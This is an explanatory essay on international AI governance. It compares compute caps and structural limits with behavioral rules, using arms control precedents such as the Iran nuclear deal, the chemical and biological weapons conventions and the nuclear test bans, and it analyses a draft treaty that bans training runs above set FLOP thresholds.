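# Limits on Resources and Structure versus Rules on Behavior in International AI Agreements

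## Two kinds of AI rule and three tests for comparing them

In an international AI agreement, states accept limits on the artificial intelligence that they, or companies under their control, may build and use. Some proposed limits apply to a system's resources and structure, such as how much computation a developer may use for it, which networks it may connect to, and whether it may alter itself. Others apply to how the system behaves, regardless of how it was built. Older treaties used both approaches, with some capping numbers of missiles and others regulating how armed forces behave. The choice is harder with AI because inspectors can count computer chips far more easily than they can tell what a model will do, yet they may learn little from the count about the danger that prompted the agreement.

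Attacks on power grids supply a concrete case. In August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were preparing attacks on Siemens industrial controllers with AI-generated scripts. Such controllers run pumps and monitor processes in the energy, water and farming industries. The hackers had disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. On December 5 the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, as Skinner reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Neither warning describes a blackout. But two rival governments might well fear that a stronger model could help someone cause one, and might draft a treaty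 clause against it. Two purely illustrative candidates:

- **Computation clause:** No party shall train, or let anyone on its territory train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total.
- **Conduct clause:** No party shall build or operate an AI system that helps anyone disrupt an electricity grid.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Each clause is a specification, an exact statement of what the agreement requires, written so that somebody can judge compliance. The computation clause is a resource bound, which limits how much a developer uses of something, such as computation, memory, or data sent over a network. A structural bound limits how engineers build or connect a system, for example by forbidding any outside network link. The conduct clause is a behavioral rule, which states what a system must do or must never do.

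A training run that uses n chips, each sustaining r operations a second for t seconds, performs C = n × r × t operations in total. The computation clause requires that C ≤ B, where B is 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 290 days to reach that limit. An inspector with trustworthy readings of n, r and t can check compliance by multiplying them. A structural bound concerns a configuration at a given moment, such as a machine room with no cable leading out of it. An inspector can check this by looking, but the finding holds only until someone reconnects a cable.

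The conduct clause has a different logical form. Let f(x, s) be what the system does given input x in situation s, and let H be the set of actions that help disrupt a grid. The clause requires that f(x, s) lie outside H for every x and every s. Nearly all the difficulty of checking this comes from the words "for every". A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. Even a million harmless answers would leave almost all of these inputs unchecked, and a single harmful answer breaks the rule. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the situation. A script that probes a controller for weaknesses is routine maintenance when a utility's own engineer runs it, but may be sabotage when a stranger does.

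The contrast is slightly less sharp than this notation suggests. The computation clause covers every training run on a state's territory, including undeclared runs, so it also contains an implicit "for every", which ranges over places instead of inputs. That version is easier to handle because chips, unlike sentences, are scarce and physical.

### How developers train and run a model

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three inputs to making a model: data, algorithms and computing hardware. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text slightly better. Developers then adjust the model in further stages. One of these, reinforcement learning,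 rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as a program that runs correctly. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observed that training the largest models took thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, whereas using a trained model generally took much less computation. They concluded that limits on computation work best at the training stage. Once a model is trained, anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but the model leaked onto the message board 4chan. Their account is now somewhat dated because reasoning models use far more computation at inference, working through a problem at length before they answer. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that this can add new capabilities without another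 training run. A clause that limits only training computation would miss those gains.

### The three tests

The first test of any rule is whether states that distrust each other can verify it, meaning that each can gain confidence that the other is keeping the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two roles from computer security, a Prover who tries to demonstrate compliance, perhaps falsely, and a Verifier who tries to find out whether the claim is true. The usual standard for verification is less than complete certainty. Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defense, wanted it to be good enough to catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit, and *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adopts this standard for AI. The hardest part is catching the violation in time.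 Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning, and under the conduct clause there might be no sure sign of a breach until the blackout.

How much doubt to tolerate remains a political decision. In early 1963, Daley recalls, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no technical expert had derived either number. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

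A second test is whether rival states would accept the rule. Because no outside authority can force a state to honor an arms agreement, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, states generally rely on reciprocity, with each holding back as long as the other does. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness and conclude that governments mostly give up weapons that are not especially valuable to them. Governments have denounced chemical weapons more widely than nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Agreement is also easier when the rules are clear and simple and only a few parties are needed. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* treats willingness as separate from verification and prior to it, since ways to prove compliance are of little use to governments that do not want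 a deal.

The two grid clauses look very different on this test. The computation clause draws a clear line, but states would give up a lot by accepting it, because a ceiling on training also holds back medical research, commerce and intelligence work. A state that expects a lasting lead has the least reason to accept that loss, and Daley says the same of even a mild agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. The conduct clause seems easier to accept, because few governments would publicly defend helping strangers black out a city. But some military planners probably value the option of blacking out an enemy's city, and a state might sign such a clause readily because it expects that nobody can check compliance.

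The third test is how closely a rule tracks the danger. Negotiators often limit a proxy, which is something they can measure and believe is related to the harm. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a pretraining run "sometimes a proxy for risk", and they chose to study limits on it partly because the methods for checking it are easy to lay out. The computation clause can fail in two ways as a defense of the grid. It would block an enormous model that only forecasts the weather, and it would permit a small one that writes excellent code for attacking controllers. The second failure becomes more likely over time because of algorithmic progress, which means better methods that produce a more capable model from the same computation. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computation needed for a given score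 on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If that pace held for the models a treaty is meant to control, then after five years a developer could stay under the same ceiling and build a model that would once have needed about a hundred times as much computation.

The conduct clause names the harm directly, so it should track that harm well, but only if its drafters can define "helps." The August scripts posed as monitoring tools. If a model refused to write anything like them, it would be useless to grid defenders, but if it wrote them for anyone with a plausible story, it would constantly break the rule. Baker and colleagues note that verification does not solve this general problem. Even when a state can show that it trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that the model scores below Y on a risk test, someone still has to determine whether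 X or Y has much to do with the original concern.

### Proofs, meters and test scores

The strongest evidence of compliance is a formal proof, a machine-checkable mathematical demonstration that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. A proof can cover every input, as a behavioral rule requires, but its guarantee holds only to the extent that the assumptions about the real grid and attacker are true.

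Physical and cryptographic verification establishes narrower facts, such as how much power a set of chips drew or whether a computer ran the code its owner declared. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* favors checking computation because it is detectable and quantifiable, while present techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties. The board's options include tamper-detecting power meters, which measure energy use but cannot show what the chips are computing, and neutral data centers that rivals build and guard jointly. They also include confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs and learn only the result, though the board doubts that it would withstand every state's attacks. Much of the evidence these methods could provide would be strong but is unavailable in practice. The board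 reports that expert estimates for developing verification hardware that would satisfy rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Test results are weaker but much easier to get. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and a facility for the grid already exists. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) presents Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and AI agents in power systems. A good result there would show only how a system behaved in the scenarios the testers thought of. According to Scher and Thiergart, rivals must also make sure they are testing the right model, protect both sides' secrets during the test, and have a test that works. Cryptography may help confirm the model's identity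 and protect the secrets, but it cannot improve a poor test. A pass may not last either. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could update its software once the inspectors have left, which is far quicker than building another missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, while AI has no analogous method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur.

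### What inspection gives away

A state that opens its facilities to prove compliance shows its rival other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this trade-off between transparency and security as the main impediment to arms control, and they model it as a bargain between two states. State B can secretly invest in arms at a cost k, and in any one period the investment succeeds with probability λ. State A, watching from outside, detects an investment with probability τ. As long as B behaves, A can reward it out of a surplus S, the value that the two save by avoiding an arms race or a war. If B stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only when

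δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where G is how much better off B would be newly armed than under punishment, and δ is the weight that both states put on the future. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating; the right side is the temptation. With λ at 0.1, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts the term in brackets from 0.19 to 0.91, so better detection makes a deal much easier to sustain. The trouble is that the inspections which raise τ may also reveal where B's forces are weak, and so leave B worse off if war comes. When that effect is severe, no degree of openness satisfies both sides. Iraq after the Gulf War is one of their cases. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would exploit them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and they find that it was not doing so to hide weapons.

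Checking compliance can reveal sensitive information, and this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), contrasts a missile silo, which is fixed and distinctive, with a fermenter that may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large AI data center falls somewhere between. Its size and power supply make it visible, but the same chips may serve commercial products and military programs, and a monitor who checks the total could learn how fast the state can mobilize computation. Harack and colleagues are less worried about on-site inspectors, who would see the layout, the hardware and its connections and very little else. The problem is worse for the conduct clause, because a Verifier needs access to the model itself to test it, and a thorough set of test questions would amount to a catalogue of ways to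 attack a grid.

### Showing that something is not happening

A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. As Harack and colleagues observe, an honest state with no secret program can look just like a dishonest one that hides its program well. They describe a partial remedy for anything physical and finite, which is to account for as much of it as possible. If the Verifier knows a state's stock of chips and can confirm what most of them did, any violation must fit within the unverified remainder. With total capacity T and verified use V over a period, no run in that period can have broken the computation clause if T − V ≤ B.

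When a state owns many chips, even a small unaccounted share is a lot of computation. A state that owns a million of the chips in the earlier example, and accounts for 95 percent of their working time, still has the equivalent of 50,000 chips to spare, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The subtraction also gives the wrong answer if the state has secret chips, which is why Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the declared uses of computation comply and checking that no large undeclared uses exist. Still, the remainder is a quantity that fuller declarations or better meters can shrink. No such subtraction is possible for the conduct clause, because harmful answers do not come out of a limited stock. Confirming a billion harmless answers does not reduce the number of harmful ones that could still be produced.

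Several proposals do not fit neatly into either kind of rule. A ceiling on a measured ability, such as how well a model predicts text, is a bound in form because it keeps a number below a limit, but the number comes from testing what the system does. Other proposals use a computation threshold only to decide which models must undergo tests of behavior. A ban on self-improving AI could be either kind, depending on whether it forbids giving a system any power to change its own weights or forbids the system from improving itself by any means.

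## Limits on weapons and rules on conduct in arms control treaties

States have used both kinds of rule to control weapons for decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, included both. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

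### How the Iran deal bought a year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A power plant typically needs 3 to 5 percent and a bomb about 90 percent. Iran enriches uranium by feeding uranium hexafluoride gas through cascades of centrifuges. The negotiators worked backward from breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials said they had designed the deal to keep breakout time at one year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* A year would give other governments time to notice a violation and respond.

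The main limits appear in EEAS's *Annex I*, the list of Iran's nuclear commitments as the European Union's diplomatic service published it:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the first-generation IR-1 type, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
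| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment, no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Centrifuge research using uranium | Four newer types only, in small numbers | 10 years |

The arithmetic that joins these numbers is short enough to do by hand. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post of admittedly crude calculations, starts from the fact that a cascade neither creates nor destroys uranium. Suppose F kilograms of feed go in, and P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste come out. If f, p and q are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, then

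F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·q

which together give F/P = (p − q)/(f − q). With feed at 3.67 percent, product at 90 percent and waste at 1.5 percent, the ratio is about 40. A bomb's worth of product, 25 kilograms, therefore takes about 1,000 kilograms of feed.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on both the amount of material and how far the cascade enriches it:

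Work = P·V(p) + T·V(q) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Making a kilogram of 3.67 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4.7 separative work units (SWU), so making 1,000 kilograms takes about 4,700. Turning those 1,000 kilograms into 25 kilograms at 90 percent takes only about 1,000 SWU more. Over four-fifths of the work is already done at 3.67 percent, a level that sounds harmless, so the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had to cap the uranium stockpile as well as the centrifuges.

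Breakout time is then roughly the remaining work divided by the rate of working:

t = (W − S)/c

Here W is the total, 5,700 SWU. S is the work already stored in the permitted stockpile, about 1,400 SWU, and c is what the permitted centrifuges can do in a year, about 5,000 SWU. That gives ten months. The post also lets Iran install two more cascades a month once it starts to cheat, which cuts the figure to nine months, and then allows time for rearranging the cascades, which brings it closer to a year. (It counts the whole 300 kilograms as uranium, although about a third of the gas is fluorine. Correcting for that would add most of a month.)

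A cap on the number of machines is weak by itself, because c also depends on how efficient each machine is. According to *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), the cap on kinds of centrifuge mattered more than the cap on their number, and by June 2025 Iran's best machines were about six times as efficient as those of 2015. If all 5,060 permitted machines had been that efficient, the formula would give less than two months. The deal therefore restricted research too. For ten years, Iran needed approval from a joint commission of the parties to develop a new type of centrifuge as far as a mechanical prototype.

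Analysts disagreed about how long the margin would last. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's confidential enrichment plan, estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13 even if Iran complied. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* projected that limits on advanced machines would keep total capacity level through that year. It also stressed that breakout time measures only the production of uranium gas. Building a weapon from the gas would take at least several more months, and a state would be unlikely to rely on a single untested bomb. Breakout time was a cautious proxy in those respects, but it did not cover a secret plant, the route that American intelligence thought more likely.

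To guard against secret plants, the parties agreed to let inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor the supplies that any plant would need. They could track uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotor tubes for 20. If the inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran could dispute the matter for up to 24 days before it had to act on their concerns.

The verification was strong, but it depended on governments continuing to want the deal. *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* (Bunn, 2026) recounts how the United States withdrew in 2018, which freed Iran to enrich uranium further, build better centrifuges and abandon the extra inspections. By 2021 Iran had deployed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) judged that it could conceivably make a bomb's worth of material in a few months.

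The Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency cannot verify what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, potentially enough for ten bombs. Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while it faces American military threats, and it fears that others will exploit information about its program. This is a severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, since a report on where Iran keeps its uranium could also help an attacker choose targets.

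A new deal might not restore the year either. *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran could now install six cascades of the better machines every month, in which case even an agreement that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would give only six or seven months. Iran may no longer have enough machines to work that fast, but outsiders do not know what it has in storage.

### A conduct rule in the same deal

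Section T of the annex to the Iran nuclear deal forbids activities that could contribute to the design of a nuclear explosive device. For example, Iran may not use computer models to simulate one, or develop certain detonation systems without approval. The section contains no quantities. A Reuters report carried by Business Recorder noted that, unlike many other parts of the deal, the section does not mention the IAEA or explain how to verify compliance. Russia concluded that the agency had no authority over the section, while Western powers and the agency itself disagreed. When Reuters asked the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, whether it had the means to check, he replied, "Our tools are limited." Murphy (2017), in *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*, reported that Amano wanted the parties to specify the technology involved and what inspectors could do.

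The Carnegie Endowment (2017) defended the arrangement. The agency's August 2017 report listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying, and Amano never said that inspectors had failed at any task. Still, it is hard to see how they could have ruled out a simulation on an ordinary office computer, whereas they could count centrifuges in the same country without any dispute of this kind. The comparison is not quite fair, because the drafters gave Section T no inspection procedure, though perhaps they left it out because nobody could think of a good one.

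### Germ weapons: a ban on purpose, with no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention depends almost entirely on a rule about purpose. Its parties may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The convention sets no numerical limits, and they would have meant little because a state with a legal vial and a large fermenter could quickly grow an illegal stockpile. A bacterial culture that doubles every hour grows about a thousandfold in ten hours.

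The convention set up no inspection body. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials doubted this but could not disprove it. Moscow did not admit to the program until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

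Inspections might not have settled the question. When British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991, they saw equipment that looked like part of a weapons program, but their hosts gave innocent explanations for it. Daley writes that later negotiations over an inspection system failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

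Governments readily accepted the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention. Richard Nixon had already renounced American germ weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union gave up very little by making a promise that nobody could check. Yet of the four agreements, it is the one whose scope best matches the danger it addresses. It covers any germ that someone might engineer in the future, so it needs no amendment when biology advances. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons also have to decide whether to regulate a purpose when there is little to count.

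### Chemical weapons: a ban on purpose, plus lists

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention begins with a similar ban. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. The convention also sets up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and three lists of chemicals with limits on holdings or thresholds for declaration. The first list covers nerve agents such as sarin, which have hardly any civilian use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for research, medicine and protection. The second includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. A plant must declare it if it handles more than a tonne a year. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which plants must declare above 30 tonnes.

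These figures did not come from a calculation like the one for Iran, but they make rough military sense. One tonne would be of little use on a battlefield compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared. The limit protects much less against terrorists. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of impure sarin.

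Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of the declared stockpiles, which totaled more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. The problems have come from undeclared weapons and unlisted chemicals. Chlorine is not listed because it has so many civilian uses, including water treatment, and the organization's investigators found that Syrian forces dropped it on towns after Syria joined the treaty in 2013. The Novichok nerve agents were not listed either when someone used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the parties added them the following year. The treaty's general ban already made these attacks illegal, but routine inspections of listed chemicals would not have given warning of them. A party that suspects secret work can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another party's territory, but no government did so in the treaty's first quarter-century.

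Rival states accepted all this after more than a decade of talks, in which the chemical industry helped work out how to protect trade secrets. Such acceptance remains unusual. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts only one other major non-nuclear arms control agreement with verification requirements since the Second World War. That treaty covered conventional forces in Europe, and its parties have since abandoned it.

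### Nuclear tests: conduct that leaves traces

The 1963 test ban is a rule on conduct, but each side could verify it from outside the other's borders. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A bomb that explodes in the open air scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect thousands of kilometers away. The ground traps most of the debris from an underground explosion, so outsiders had to rely on seismic waves, which were sometimes ambiguous.

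The two sides therefore argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Foreign specialists would have visited the site of a suspicious tremor to look for physical evidence of a test, and Soviet leaders feared that they would also spy. A technical argument made the dispute worse. Daley describes cavity decoupling, in which a tester muffles the seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters emphasized how hard decoupling would be and what a cheater would risk. The treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers moved their testing underground and kept developing new warheads for decades.

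In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. They relied on seismic waves to check compliance, since larger explosions produce stronger waves, but the strength of the waves also depends on the rock. American analysts initially used a relationship drawn from tests in Nevada, which overestimated the size of explosions in the harder rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States then accused the Soviet Union of likely violations that many seismologists doubted. Detection has improved a great deal since. Baker reports that the network built to monitor the complete ban of 1996 has about 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's known tests, even though that ban has never entered into force.

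### Does AI have a theory like the one for uranium?

These cases only partly support the idea that inspectors do better with quantities, especially where a physical theory ties the quantity to the danger. American and Soviet inspectors verified missile limits largely by looking, counting and using tape measures, with no calculation resembling breakout time. The 1963 treaty set no quantity, but states could verify it because the forbidden act leaves unmistakable traces. In the Iran deal, theory mattered most for choosing the numbers, because negotiators could use it to calculate how much warning they would lose by allowing another thousand centrifuges. Section T and the germ weapons ban set no meaningful number, and violations would not leave reliable traces.

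The closest equivalent in AI is scaling laws, which are curves fitted to experimental results. They show that a model's errors in predicting data fall fairly smoothly as developers increase computation and data. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges companies to resume publishing how training computation, data and model design correlate with capabilities. But a curve for average prediction error does not show when a model becomes able to attack a power grid. Nobody can estimate how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous model as confidently as physicists can estimate that enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes 5,700 SWU.

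The breakout time for AI also changes. In the formula, W is here the computation needed for some dangerous ability, and c is the computation a state can use in a year. W is nearly constant for uranium because it depends on physics, but for AI it falls as methods improve. If it halves every year, chip limits that leave a year's warning today will leave six months' warning a year from now.

Iran's better centrifuges eroded the margin in much the same way, by raising c. Negotiators could restrict that research because engineers have to test centrifuges at a physical site, and the deal confined all tests with uranium to one pilot plant. Research on better training methods is harder to restrict, because a method is an idea that researchers can often test on a modest number of chips. This is also a problem for a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation, such as the one that Scher,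 Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose together with restrictions on dangerous research.

### Baker's study, and how far chips resemble uranium

Baker examines what the record of nuclear verification implies for AI, considering only one fairly favorable case. Developers in this case train models on thousands of specialized chips, which contain mechanisms that help inspectors, such as an activity log that reveals tampering. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than the ones states have already managed with nuclear weapons.

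Much of the optimism comes from the track record of nuclear treaties. For each of three kinds of treaty (those that prevent the spread of weapons, limit arsenals or ban tests), the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. This is limited evidence, because the systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and Baker acknowledges that the record would not include violations that stayed secret.

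Weaker inspection systems have failed. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Iraq pursued a bomb in buildings next to some of them. Inspectors learned how close Iraq had come to building one only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared sites, but evaluations are still slow. For 2021, the agency had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol to determine whether they were free of undeclared nuclear activity. Inspectors also depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

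One of Baker's two preparations is for engineers to develop chip checks that protect secrets, resist tampering and do not cost too much. Inspectors of nuclear missiles solved a simpler version of this problem by counting warheads under soft covers that hid their design. It is much less certain that engineers can do the same for chips, as shown by the spread of estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected. The other preparation is to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments can extend when they are willing. Nuclear inspection grew this way, from research reactors to every declared facility and eventually to undeclared ones.

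Scientists can begin work on verification before diplomats agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley recommends this model for AI but warns that two decades would be too long. Chinese and Western researchers are at least writing about verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

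Chips resemble uranium in several ways that help an inspector. They are physical, countable and hard to make, they have both civilian and military uses, and their supply chain is even more concentrated than uranium's. But enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for heat and power use instead, but concede that a cheater might build a data center underground or inside a power plant. Those signals could reveal that a data center exists but would reveal little about what it is doing. To catch a forbidden training run, they think, inspectors at the site would probably need chips that log their own activity.

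The analogy is weakest for the finished product. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is not used up by the work it does. The counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model, but a model can be copied, which makes it closer to the vial of germs. Missing uranium has to be somewhere, and when Iran shipped enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 deal, it no longer had that uranium. A state that surrendered a model's weights, however, could keep a perfect copy, and no inspector could establish that it had not.

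## A ban on training runs above a set amount of computation

Copies of a trained model are very hard to account for, so governments that want to keep a dangerous model from existing have to act before anyone trains it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty that would do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which might take decades.

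Article I forbids the parties to build superintelligence by any means, and Article II defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government could safely test a model for that. The draft therefore includes a presumption. If anyone trains a model beyond certain amounts of computation without permission, the parties must assume that the aim was superintelligence. The ban states the purpose, but the numbers do nearly all of the work:

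| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100 is an Nvidia chip designed for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training here means any process that adjusts a model's weights, so the limits cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but not inference.

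This cap is one-hundredth of the one in the illustrative computation clause, and some developers had already exceeded it by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, which is very little for a government.

Models that already exist would stay legal. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using these models, so they limit only how much further anyone may train them. Hackers who use today's models to write scripts for attacking the electricity grid could continue to do so, but the cap would keep them from getting better models later.

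A developer who wants to train in the monitored range must first hand over all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only methods from an approved list, and the coalition's technical staff can pause the run if the model starts to show worrying abilities. The staff can also permit runs above the cap for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. This exception might allow a huge weather model, which partly answers the complaint that a computation limit blocks harmless systems. But someone must then decide whether a particular model is harmless, and negotiators chose a numerical limit partly to avoid such arguments.

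### Why the draft limits computation

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can say with confidence what that will be until someone has trained and tested the model. By then, MIRI argues, it may be impossible to contain. Testing is also unreliable, because evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do. A developer can, however, estimate the FLOP for a training run before it starts, and an inspector can check the estimate.

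Scaling laws do not solve this problem, because they hold only while a developer's methods and data quality stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

MIRI calls its cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. The number has no derivation like the one behind Iran's centrifuge limits. MIRI compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake.

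Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests as a precedent for their cap. The comparison makes the cap look slightly better than it is, because explosive yield is a large part of what makes a bomb dangerous, whereas computation is only one ingredient of an AI model, and developers keep learning to do more with less of it.

### Sixteen chips for two years

The line at 16 chips follows from the cap. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Running 16 of them at that speed for 730 days gives

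16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (730 × 86,400) ≈ 10²⁴

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The same 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in just over a week.

Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data. At half use, the two years become four, and at a third they become six. But an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the draft counts each of those as a full operation so that developers cannot hide computation by switching formats. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half use, which they call realistic but optimistic. These two adjustments cancel, so the answer is again two years.

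MIRI thinks inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. It hopes that few people would run one for two years, and that somebody might notice if they did. Ten such clusters working together could do the same computation in 73 days. Whether they could work together depends on the network between them, which negotiators can limit separately. Because the thresholds apply to each run, inspectors would also have to stop a developer from dividing one large run into a hundred small ones.

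### Finding the chips and tracking new ones

Verification starts with an inventory. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each party must move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and register the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, which keeps owners from reporting chips as scrap and installing them somewhere else.

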